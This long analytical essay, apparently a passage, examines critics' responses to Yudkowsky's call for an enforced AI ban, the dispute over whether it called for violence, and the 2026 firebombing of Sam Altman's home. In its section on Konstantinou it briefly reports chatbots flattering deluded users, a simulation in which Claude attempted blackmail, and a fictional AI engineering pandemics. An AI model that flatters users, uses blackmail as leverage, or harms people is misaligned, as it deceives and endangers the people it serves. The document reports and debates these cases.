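The diagnosis also fits Yudkowsky's history badly. By Watkins's own account, the young Yudkowsky was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence and believed that people could live forever as digital copies. A man driven mainly by fear of death would want that technology soon, but Yudkowsky now asks governments to put it off indefinitely. He changed his estimate of the danger, and Watkins doesn't examine why.

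Watkins makes some arguments alongside the jokes. He draws on the critic Frank Kermode, who thought that stories about the end of the world let people impose a shape on history. That is a reason to be wary of prophets, but it applies equally to false alarms and true ones. Watkins also doubts that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. If he's right, "smarter than people" is vaguer than Yudkowsky supposes. Premise D could still hold, because a machine would only have to be better than people at whatever wins a conflict, much as Stockfish is better at chess without being clever in general.

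*Everyone Dies?* (2026), a column on the American site This Is Common Sense, is gentler. The columnist was glad to read Neil Chilson's Reason magazine review of the book, which he called a "debunking" of the "AI Will Destroy Us All meme". Calling an argument a meme suggests that it spreads because it is fashionable, but a fashionable argument can still be true.

Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, reviewed the book for the magazine Arc under the subtitle "AI doomerism as fan fiction". He suggests that critics who call Yudkowsky a "techno-cult leader" may be right. But he writes that he wouldn't have bothered with the review if he thought "dismissing them was advisable", and he devotes much of it to the argument.

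Konstantinou objects that the authors confuse the range of preferences a mind could have with the preferences an AI is likely to have. Most conceivable goals leave no room for happy people, but engineers don't pick goals at random. This directly challenges premise B. He admits that the authors have some evidence, such as chatbots that flatter deluded users and a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail. Those failures show that training can produce behavior nobody wanted, but not that it will produce indifference to human life.

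Konstantinou also doubts that an AI would grab all the power it could. "My desire to cross the street does not compel me to conquer the city," he writes, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. The example is good, but one reason pedestrians don't try to conquer cities is that they would lose. A defender of the book can reply that a system able to win easily faces a different choice. Konstantinou could answer that people often don't want to take more even when they might easily get away with it, so the dispute returns to what the system would want.

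The book's fictional chapters, in which an AI called Sable engineers pandemics, leave it open to the charge of being science fiction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the story "one possible scenario", and Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not a prediction. Konstantinou accepts this but objects to their certainty about how every such story must end.

His best point is that the ban could eventually give anyone as confident in extinction as Yudkowsky grounds for watching everybody all the time. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it must be physically possible to make AI far more efficient, and someday a dangerous system might run in a place too small for inspectors to find. Yudkowsky would lower the ceiling on computing power as AI became more efficient, but in the essay he never says how much surveillance he would accept to enforce it.

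## The charge that the essay called for violence

The people who laughed at the essay mostly ignored the airstrike sentence, but other critics wrote about little else and accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. According to Shapira in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a podcast debate from April 2026, Marc Andreessen made the accusation on Twitter immediately after publication. Andreessen is an investor whose firm owns stakes in AI companies. Mike Solana made the accusation at greater length less than a week after the essay, in Pirate Wires, the newsletter he founded. Solana also worked at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that would probably have lost money if governments had shut AI development down. Some of the columnists who wrote about an attempted firebombing in 2026 used much the same argument as Solana.

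### Solana's case

Solana begins by asking why people in the technology industry say they fear AI, and answers that they do it for status. He writes that announcing that everybody is about to die has become a way to show that you understand something most people don't, so people with a reputation for thoughtfulness are afraid to call the idea silly. He thinks they let the airstrike sentence pass for the same reason.

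That may well describe part of Yudkowsky's audience. But people also show off by saying true things, so we can learn little about the danger from their motive. Fear of AI also wasn't seen as a mark of intelligence everywhere in 2023, as the laughter at the White House showed.

Solana then argues that Yudkowsky's extinction scenario is speculation and that "the only non-speculative violence" in it is the kind Yudkowsky proposed. This is partly right, because air forces exist and superhuman AI doesn't, so we know that states could carry out such a strike. But the strike is hypothetical too. It would require a treaty that nobody had drafted and governments that believed in the danger, and Solana leaves out that belief when he imagines the bombing.

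Solana cites a precedent from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another physicist, argued that even a minuscule risk of this was reason enough to stop. The work went on, Solana writes, and now we have nuclear power. He leaves out that Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found such a reaction practically impossible. The project continued because Bethe had answered the objection, and nobody had a comparable calculation for AI in 2023.

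Solana admits that Teller is a single anecdote, but says the people who predict an AI apocalypse have none. They couldn't have one, because nobody would have survived human extinction to report it.

Near the end, Solana concedes more than he seems to notice. He agrees that it is dangerous and stupid to build something nobody understands, and he wants far more transparency from AI companies. If somebody showed him real evidence of an impending apocalypse, he writes, he might say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds". He is joking, but he accepts the form of Yudkowsky's argument, that a great enough danger would justify force. He disputes the size of the danger, which is *p* in the formula from the first section.

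His last words to people who talk like Yudkowsky are a warning: "You're going to get someone killed."

### Would believers act?

The column centers on a comparison between people who warn of AI doom and opponents of abortion. Solana, who is pro-choice, says he never really believed most of the people who called abortion murder, because surely they would attack a factory down the block that was killing newborn babies. He believed only the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics. He applies the same test to Yudkowsky, who goes on podcasts instead of arming himself, and to the average "expert" who warns of doom but behaves like a moderate, and concludes that they can't believe what they say.

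The argument assumes that anyone who believed AI was about to kill everybody would use violence to stop it, and that these people don't use violence. Nearly all of them don't, but many people who believe something terrible is happening or coming don't turn to violence either. Most American abolitionists thought slavery monstrous and never took up arms with John Brown. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay, gives the example of people after 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread from country to country until somebody used them. They worked on treaties and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it, because that would not have stopped any government from wanting a bomb.

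Solana's test can't distinguish someone who is only pretending to believe from a sincere believer who refrains from violence. Such a believer may think violence wouldn't work, think it wrong whatever it achieves, or be afraid of prison.

The comparison with abortion is also weakest where his argument depends on it. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and gets one clinic closed may believe that this will save some children. But Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than reduce the number of deaths by 5 percent.

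The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz spotted another oddity in Solana's argument. Solana says that the people giving these warnings don't believe them, since believers would kill, and also that the warnings will lead to a killing. The two claims are compatible, because the leaders could be insincere while an unstable reader takes them at their word, which is roughly what Solana has in mind. But together the claims mean that nothing believers do could count in their favor, since a peaceful believer counts as a fraud and a violent one as proof that the belief is dangerous.

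### What counts as a call for violence

Mowshowitz also gave one of the fullest replies to the charge. He argued that people ordinarily use "call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful acts without the backing of a state, for launching a war, or for some other specific and imminent attack. He agreed with Yudkowsky that force stands behind every law and treaty, but he thought asking for a law was different. If asking for an enforced treaty were a call for violence, nearly every political demand would be one too.

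He had a practical reason for wanting a narrow meaning of "violence". If the word covers both an enforced treaty and a firebomb, people can't use it to condemn only the firebomb. Mowshowitz urged readers not to commit any violence over AI or encourage other private citizens to do so.

The reply is weak in its definition of violence. Mowshowitz counts launching a war as violence, and a strike on a country outside the agreement could easily start one. Military action by a state can still be violence, and a columnist who urged the government to bomb a neighbor for its oil would be calling for it. The airstrike sentence is defensible because it proposes a conditional threat meant to deter. A promise to defend an ally works the same way, and people don't usually call that a demand for war.

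Mowshowitz makes this point but gives more space to the one about laws. He also admits that he would have left out both the airstrike sentence and the nuclear sentence, which would have made the essay less explicit.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defines violence a little differently. In ordinary language, Yudkowsky writes, violence means force that people can't predict or avoid, whereas they can learn what they owe the tax office and pay it. A government thinking of building a data center can likewise predict and avoid an announced airstrike, but it isn't clear that the people living next door can. One commenter on that piece also objected that predictable force and state force are different things. When Parliament fought Charles I, the commenter argued, the king had broken the rules. States can be capricious, so the fact that a state uses force isn't enough to distinguish it from violence.

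On his podcast, Liron Shapira debated John Alioto over what counts as a call for violence. Shapira thinks there is about an even chance that AI will irreversibly ruin the future by 2050, and he supports a ban. Alioto is an independent AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google. He held that any appeal for violent action is a call for violence, even when the action would be lawful and morally justified. Shapira asked whether that included a policy of shooting intruders at critical infrastructure. Alioto said it did, but that such a policy was justified.

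Alioto's best objection was about countries that hadn't signed the treaty. He imagined that France stayed out and had a large data center in Paris that only streamed video games. As he read the essay, any member state could bomb the data center on the word of its own intelligence service. Shapira partly agreed, saying that if the United States and China were the only countries to have accepted the ban, a strike on France would be "an internationally lawless thing to do".

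Alioto won that point but then weakened it considerably by saying he would have had no complaint if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike", even though he would have understood the phrase to include military action. That wording would still allow a strike on the data center in Paris. He argued that a vague phrase lets a coalition choose something milder, such as sanctions. Shapira answered that governments might then settle for a billion-dollar fine, which a country hoping to get rich from superhuman AI would happily pay. Alioto agreed that a token penalty wouldn't work.

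By this stage the writers were arguing about vocabulary. The essay advocates violence by governments under specified conditions, and it doesn't ask anybody to commit violence now. A critic who calls that a "call for violence" isn't lying, but should explain who would use force and when, because most readers will otherwise picture a bombing by an individual.

Yudkowsky complains that some opponents have gone further and invented quotations, including one about "nuking" data centers. However, a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* found an interview from before the TIME essay in which he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Another reader then quoted his response, in which he wrote that he had been speaking off the cuff and had forgotten the remark, and added, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing".

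### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on Friday, 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston. The attack injured nobody.

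Officers found kerosene, a lighter and a document about "our impending extinction". The complaint alleges that Moreno-Gama wrote in the document that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), prosecutors say the document listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors and urged readers to continue his "work".

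Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which, together with a further charge, carry 19 years to life in prison, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis. After a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted in a statement quoted in El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). Each side has an obvious reason for its description, but both descriptions could be true, since a person can be psychotic and still make plans.

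Columnists soon connected the attack with other events. Two days later, police arrested two people over gunfire near the same house. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* treated this as a second attack by followers of the movement, and Wes Martin's *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, in RealClearMarkets, treated it as a further step down a "slippery slope". But Casey Newton noted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. Newton also mentioned an attack in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councilor who supported a data center. The shooter left a note reading "no data centers". The note did not mention extinction, and people oppose data centers for many reasons.

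After the attack, critics of the essay claimed that writing like Yudkowsky's had caused it, that his reasoning permits such attacks no matter who commits them, and that his tone makes them more likely. These claims often appeared in the same paragraph, but each needs different evidence, and someone can consistently believe any one of them without the others.

### Whether the essay caused the attack

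The essay caused the attack only if Moreno-Gama threw the bomb, had read the essay, and acted differently because of it. A court has to decide whether he threw the bomb. Martin comes closest to showing that Moreno-Gama had read the essay. He describes a "curious internet nerd" who loved using ChatGPT to cheat on his homework and became a "crusader" after reading critics such as Yudkowsky. Martin then quotes Yudkowsky's phrase "literally everyone on Earth will die", which appears in the TIME essay, but he doesn't say that Moreno-Gama read it there.

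Many other influences could have reached Moreno-Gama between the essay and the attack. He was about 17 when TIME published the essay. About a year later he joined a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and he posted about 34 messages there over two years. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence. Its moderators flagged one as ambiguous and gave him a warning, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Martin, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Moreno-Gama suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" in online chats months before his arrest, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Mangione's case has nothing to do with AI, so Moreno-Gama had at least one model for violence that he didn't get from Yudkowsky.

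Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the writer whose words Moreno-Gama can be shown to have used. According to Martin, Moreno-Gama's manifesto quotes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and refers to his estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". (Martin says the FBI hasn't released the manifesto, so he probably means posts on Moreno-Gama's Substack.) Martin rightly insists that Amodei bears no responsibility, but there is less evidence against Yudkowsky than against Amodei.

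*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes three people who were less cautious. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the chat messages and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the ideas of "the Doomers" "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the three mentions the TIME essay in the remarks Wright quotes.

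Lehane's colleagues had just been threatened with death, so he could hardly be expected to be detached. His employer also gains if the public sees its fiercest critics as dangerous. Altman suggested another cause, a long and unflattering profile of him that The New Yorker had published that week. Weiss-Blatt and Krishnan, too, blamed writing they already disliked. Since all of them could do this, the evidence doesn't rule out many causes.

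The claim that the essay caused the attack is so far unproven, and the claim that Yudkowsky's work in general caused it is only somewhat better supported. If the document is genuine, ideas about AI extinction probably gave the attacker his target. But we can't tell from his reading or his chat messages whether a young man in a psychotic state would otherwise have found a different target, or none.

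### Whether its reasoning permits such attacks

The Dossier columnist mentions the TIME essay and asks people on its author's side what moral framework allows them only to write op-eds and give speeches if the threat is truly existential. The columnist argues that, on a utilitarian view, greater harms justify more extreme responses, so people who expect extinction have "no logical ceiling on justified action".

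The Dossier columnist makes Solana's argument but reaches a different conclusion. Solana concluded that these people were insincere because they were peaceful, whereas the columnist thinks that their condemnations of the attack "come off as sincere" and concludes that they haven't understood their own beliefs. According to Shapira, the writer Sarah Haider made a similar case in good faith on Twitter, saying that if she thought doom likely, she would call for violence or at least condone it. When Shapira put this to Alioto, he called it "an absolutely valid argument", presumably thinking of airstrikes, but he rejected it "categorically" once Shapira explained that the violence in question included the firebomb.

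The argument leaves out whether the violence would help. In the crudest utilitarian terms, the benefit of an attack is the number of lives at stake multiplied by how much the attack lowers the probability of losing them. If the attack doesn't lower that probability, the benefit is zero however many lives are at stake. Yudkowsky gives the example of a child with cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however certain you are that the child is dying. He also writes that if the head of Google DeepMind changed his mind and tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips. So a person who fully accepts the essay's premises still has no reason to attack Altman.

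The Dossier columnist claims that no prominent figure has answered the question. Yudkowsky published a good answer the same month, but it works only if violence would do nothing or make things worse, because even a very small benefit could appear to justify an attack. If an attack lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion, then with 8 billion people alive, it would save eight lives by a crude calculation, more than the one it might take.

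Yudkowsky argues that violence makes things worse, because movements that use it lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians. He writes that "statistics show" nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he doesn't give any. Readers asked for them, and one cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues that pooled experiments where people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made participants more favorable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest had a slightly negative effect (−0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12). These results support choosing nonviolence, but they don't establish that violence backfires. The experiments also measured opinions about a cause, which a firebomber may not be trying to improve. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten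 people out of the industry, rather than just remove one executive. Yudkowsky's examples don't address that possibility.

For this reason the moral rule matters more than the calculation. Some people asked Yudkowsky whether he would favor terrorism if it worked. According to a commenter on his essay, he said no and pointed to his older piece "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argues there that people who convince themselves they must do something terrible for the greater good are usually wrong, so they should distrust the conclusion and keep to the rule. Someone who accepts this has the limit that the Dossier columnist couldn't find. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* would have been more reassuring if it had opened with this rule.

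In 2023, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* wrote that when someone as prominent as Yudkowsky asked governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, it was time for the movement to take its own warnings about naive utilitarianism seriously. The criticism is fair, because Yudkowsky weighs nuclear war against extinction in the essay without discussing whether some acts are never permissible.

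Even so, the argument for the airstrike doesn't justify the firebombing. A data center is "rogue" only if a ban is in force everywhere else. Destroying it might then stop the only dangerous training run in the world, which is the whole justification for risking a strike. In April 2026 there was no ban, and many companies were training large models at once, so by the same reasoning an attack on one man's house was pointless.

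### Whether its tone makes attacks more likely

Wright separated responsibility from causation, which allows that a text can forbid violence and still make it more likely. He argued that nobody is morally responsible when others misuse their words and commit crimes, but that it is legitimate to ask which kinds of speech make such crimes more likely. Alioto took a similar view of the airstrike sentence. He said several times that Yudkowsky was not to blame for anyone's attack, but he also said that somebody was bound to misread language like that.

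Jordyn Abrams makes the most developed case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and feel released from ordinary rules. Her examples include Islamic State, which recruited with visions of the apocalypse, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified nearly twenty years of bombings by the disaster he expected from technology. Her closest parallel is the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist movement whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams links the group to six deaths.

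The mechanism is plausible, but these examples can't show how strong it is, because Abrams chose ones that ended in violence. She also mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said we are living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anybody. The Zizian killings also weren't aimed at AI companies.

Martin adds a case that fits better, in which a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in 2025 after saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". He then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its offices after callers warned the police that he had threatened its staff. He and Moreno-Gama were both on the edges of the same small movement, and their cases came within six months of each other. This is a reason for concern, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of the rhetoric from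 that of mental illness, or from the ordinary risk that any angry movement attracts a few violent people.

The effect could also be real but nearly impossible to detect. If a warning reaches ten million people and raises each one's chance of committing an attack by one in ten million, we should expect one additional attack. A survey would never find a difference that small. Abrams and Martin could be right even though almost every reader is harmless. That possibility alone gives writers with large audiences some reason to be careful.

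It is less clear what writers should be careful about. Alioto would have removed the word "airstrike", but neither Martin nor the Associated Press reports that Moreno-Gama ever mentioned airstrikes. They do report that he wrote about extinction, and a writer who believes AI could cause extinction can't leave that out to soften the tone. Martin would like people to stop "framing every advance as humanity's potential extinction event". Yudkowsky could easily follow that advice, since he didn't describe GPT-4 that way.

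AI executives have also contributed a good deal of frightening language about AI, as Abrams says and Newton documents. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He later signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which the Dossier columnist cites as a product of the doomers. Newton found it odd that Altman now asks others to "de-escalate the rhetoric", especially while OpenAI lobbied against laws that would have regulated it. Newton discloses at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

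Wright proposes a different cause. He thinks seeing rich men block every peaceful route to regulation may drive some people to extremes, and he names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political group that opposes candidates who favor AI rules. PauseAI likewise warned that people who have no peaceful outlet for their fears may act alone, though it has an interest in saying so because it offers such an outlet. The evidence for this theory is about as thin as the evidence that Yudkowsky's tone was to blame, but one remark by Moreno-Gama fits it. Before the attack he told a podcast interviewer that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering violence, and by April he may have decided that those means were exhausted.

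## Using the essay against AI risk warnings in general

Yudkowsky was one of many people warning about AI in the spring of 2023, and most of the others had asked for far less than he did. Some critics treated his proposal as theirs anyway, and used its harshness as a reason to stop listening to any of them. Within days, Mowshowitz complained that these critics were implying that because Yudkowsky had said something awful, nobody was allowed to argue about the danger any more.

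### From the remedy to the danger

Few critics spell the inference out. Written in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and he wants states to be ready to bomb data centers.
2. Being ready to bomb data centers is monstrous.
3. Everyone who worries that AI could kill us wants what he wants.
4. So everyone who worries that AI could kill us wants something monstrous.
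5. So AI won't kill us, or at least we needn't listen to people who say it might.

The first statement is accurate, and a reasonable person can hold the second. The third is false, because people who believe in the danger can still disagree about most of the policy. Somebody can put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, or think that ten years of safety work would be enough, or want a worldwide ban enforced by sanctions instead of bombs. In the LessWrong thread *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one commenter put the risk at about 1 percent and said it still mattered, but objected to restrictive rules.

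The last step fails even if everyone worried about AI wants airstrikes. If a doctor finds a tumor and recommends an operation that would probably kill the patient, the patient should refuse the operation but still has the tumor.

A better version of the argument is logically valid: if everything Yudkowsky assumes is true, the threat of an airstrike is justified; the threat can't be justified; so something he assumes is false. Someone could reasonably be more certain that it is wrong to risk nuclear war over a data center than of any claim about superhuman machines. But the argument doesn't show which assumption is false. If it is premise B, that the machine wouldn't care about us, the worry is unfounded. If it is the assumption that a public threat would deter a nuclear power, the danger is as large as before and we have one fewer way of dealing with it.

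### When a remedy is fair evidence

We can learn something about people from the remedies they propose. Someone who believes AI is dangerous mainly because Yudkowsky says so, and then decides that his judgment about nuclear risk is terrible, should also trust him less about AI. This doesn't weaken any reason for worry that can be checked without relying on him.

A remedy can also be fair evidence about a movement if its leaders back the remedy, if members who could easily object keep quiet, or if their shared belief requires it. The critics have a case on leadership. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Yudkowsky "perhaps the most influential person in the AI risk community".

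The critics have a weaker case when they claim that others who warn about AI risk agree with the essay. In the forum's thread about it, one member thought the proposal was normal for someone who believes advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that only Yudkowsky's frankness was unusual. Another put the risk below 20 percent and called the plan "absolutely insane". Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, which asked for a six-month pause and did not mention bombing. Critics can therefore reasonably treat the essay as evidence about one wing of the movement.

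### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared on 6 June on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that the essay was nearly 7,000 words long and that AI is central to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. The Free Press published the essay as an opinion piece titled *AI Will Save the World*.

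Andreessen describes a group of "true believers in killer AI" and links to a news story about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. He says "these actors" want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". The word "ranging" allows for differences among them, but in the next sentence he treats them all as sharing one position, writing that "they" argue for precautions that may require "large amounts of physical violence and death". Hinton had not asked for anything like that and hadn't even signed the pause letter.

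Andreessen's account of the nuclear issue becomes less accurate as his essay goes on. One of his links leads to a post on the blog MishTalk with a hostile title about "lunatics" who are "willing to risk a global nuclear war". Andreessen turns this willingness to risk nuclear war into a demand for one. Later he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and adds his own examples in brackets, including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly denied wanting such strikes.

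Andreessen uses the airstrikes to turn from whether AI is dangerous to the motives of the people who warn about it. He writes that he normally wouldn't "question their motives as well", but will do so because their position is so extreme and "already calling for physical violence". He suggests that some AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important, that safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and that the rest belong to an apocalypse cult. His arguments about AI itself, mainly that it has no goals because it isn't alive, don't depend on the airstrikes.

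Marc Andreessen calls people "Bootleggers" if they would profit from new restrictions on AI, after the criminals who got rich from Prohibition. He would profit if there were no new restrictions, so his own motives are open to the same objection. That doesn't make him wrong, just as a salary in AI safety doesn't make a researcher wrong.

In his annotations to Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs called Yudkowsky "pretty weird" and "scarcely a typical critic of AI", and pointed out that Andreessen nonetheless presents Yudkowsky's extreme views as what AI's critics in general believe. Jacobs also wrote that he sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, so he was not defending Yudkowsky's conclusion. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, made a similar complaint in its rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, saying that Andreessen was "psychoanalyzing those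 who voice concerns".

### Torres and the TESCREAL bundle

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the essay from the left. Torres spent about ten years promoting longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-term future should be a top priority, before turning against it. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that they share the hope of a technological paradise in space with trillions of inhabitants.

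Torres generalizes more carefully than Andreessen. That article presents Yudkowsky as the leader of "AI doomerism", which it treats as one of three camps. The others are a moderate camp, represented by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, and people who want to build AI as fast as possible. Torres generalizes more sharply in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, issuing a "Code Red Warning about TESCREALism" and basing much of it on Yudkowsky.

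Besides the TIME essay, Torres relies mainly on a Twitter exchange from three days later. Someone asked Yudkowsky how many people were "allowed to die" to prevent advanced AI. He replied that enough survivors should remain for "a viable reproductive population", since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres cautiously estimates that such a population would need 40,000 people, subtracts that from a world population of 8.054 billion, and concludes that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die.

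Yudkowsky gave an upper limit because he was asked about one, and on his premises the 40,000 would otherwise have died too. His answer is still chilling. Yudkowsky's defenders tend to avoid Torres's point that it hardly matters whether the first strike is conventional if it leads to a nuclear war that kills billions.

Torres's explanation of the airstrike is less convincing. Torres claims that longtermists value the trillions of people who might live in space so highly that almost any present sacrifice looks worthwhile. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. A president who takes longtermist arithmetic literally might bomb the whole country to stop him. Torres finds this "eerily similar" to the TIME essay.

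But the two cases differ in the most important number, the probability. Häggström's president has to count an astronomical number of future lives to make up for a tiny chance. Yudkowsky put the chance near 1, so his conclusion follows even if only people alive today count. In the essay, he writes about those people and their children and never mentions colonizing space.

Andreessen is also a difficulty for this argument. For a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", and Torres counts him as part of the bundle. If the same worldview leads Yudkowsky to propose bombing data centers and Andreessen to fund the companies that use them, it doesn't explain Yudkowsky's proposal. The two men disagree about how likely extinction is.

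Torres does have evidence from people other than Yudkowsky, which a claim about a movement needs. According to leaked minutes of an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, someone proposed "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution, and someone else suggested killing all AI researchers. Torres admits that it isn't clear how serious they were (one entry ends in "lol"), but also reports several anonymous threats. Still, Torres is arguing that the movement is dangerous, which could be true even if the movement is right about AI.

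*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in Asterisk, objects that Torres's case centers on the movement's fondness for wild thought experiments. That objection may apply to some of Torres's other examples, but it doesn't apply to the TIME essay, which was a policy proposal in a magazine with a print readership of 1.6 million.

Some hostile critics attacked warnings about AI risk without relying on the essay's airstrike proposal. *Stop Me Before I Kill Again* (2023), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, called the extinction statement of May 2023 "bullshit" and compared its signatories with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Those biologists were worried about their own research into recombinant DNA, so they wrote guidelines and followed them.

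### Libertarian critics

Libertarians had another reason to dislike Yudkowsky's plan, since somebody would have to watch every large computer on Earth. *AI doomers will doom us*, a self-described rant, starts with the airstrike in Yudkowsky's essay, moves on to what "the AI doomers" want, and warns of a global police state. It complains that individual liberty never came up in Yudkowsky's podcast interviews, which is a good question to put to him. But it then cites nuclear weapons as a danger that humanity handled well because "the entire world got together" to control them, and Yudkowsky was asking for something quite close to that.

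*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also asked how much liberty people should give up. It used the TIME essay to represent the whole case for extinction risk, and said we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. Choosing the essay made the case easier to dismiss, because Yudkowsky had written it in a day and left out most of his reasons.

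Other libertarians made their case without relying on Yudkowsky's essay. On 30 March, Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, opposed the pause letter, arguing that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI, probably add little safety, and be unlikely to win China's agreement. In June, Ronald Bailey of Reason (2023) listed past prophecies that had failed, including a prediction that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct by 2000, and advised taking fears about AI "with a grain of salt". False alarms are some reason for doubt, but they are evidence about people who predict disasters rather than about AI, much as the airstrike proposal is evidence about Yudkowsky. The same month, Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, rejected a worldwide ban without denying the risks, and instead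 proposed continuous communication and cooperation between countries, companies and professional bodies.

Thierer later co-wrote a more one-sided work, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which set out to document "extreme rhetoric" about AI. Because the compilers went looking for extreme statements, their collection can show that such statements exist but not how common they are.

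Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, lists the book's enforcement measures, including airstrikes, and attributes them to the two men, which is fair.

### What worried people were afraid of

People who shared the worry about AI expected the essay to be used against AI risk warnings in general. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wil Perkins opposed showing it to outsiders because it could turn newcomers against the whole movement. Another member answered that TIME had already published the essay to a mass audience and that it never mentions effective altruism. Perkins also misread the essay, writing that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes," and predicted that this kind of message would lead to terrorism.

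Another member expected the essay to alienate people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. After Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, began following Yudkowsky on Twitter, somebody in the thread saw "a path to tons of more investment in alignment". These hopes and fears were guesses made within days of the essay's publication. The only test anyone ran was the one with four friends. Even the friend who found the essay overwrought favored safeguards, which counted against the fear that it would backfire.

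A separate post on the forum examined the proposal in detail. Its author took AI risk seriously but thought threatening nuclear powers was "a really, really, really bad idea". The author asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI, or China would bomb Silicon Valley. The author put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1 percent, since giving in would invite another ultimatum. The author predicted that they would instead speed up their research and hide their data centers, which would raise the risk of war without reducing the risk from AI.

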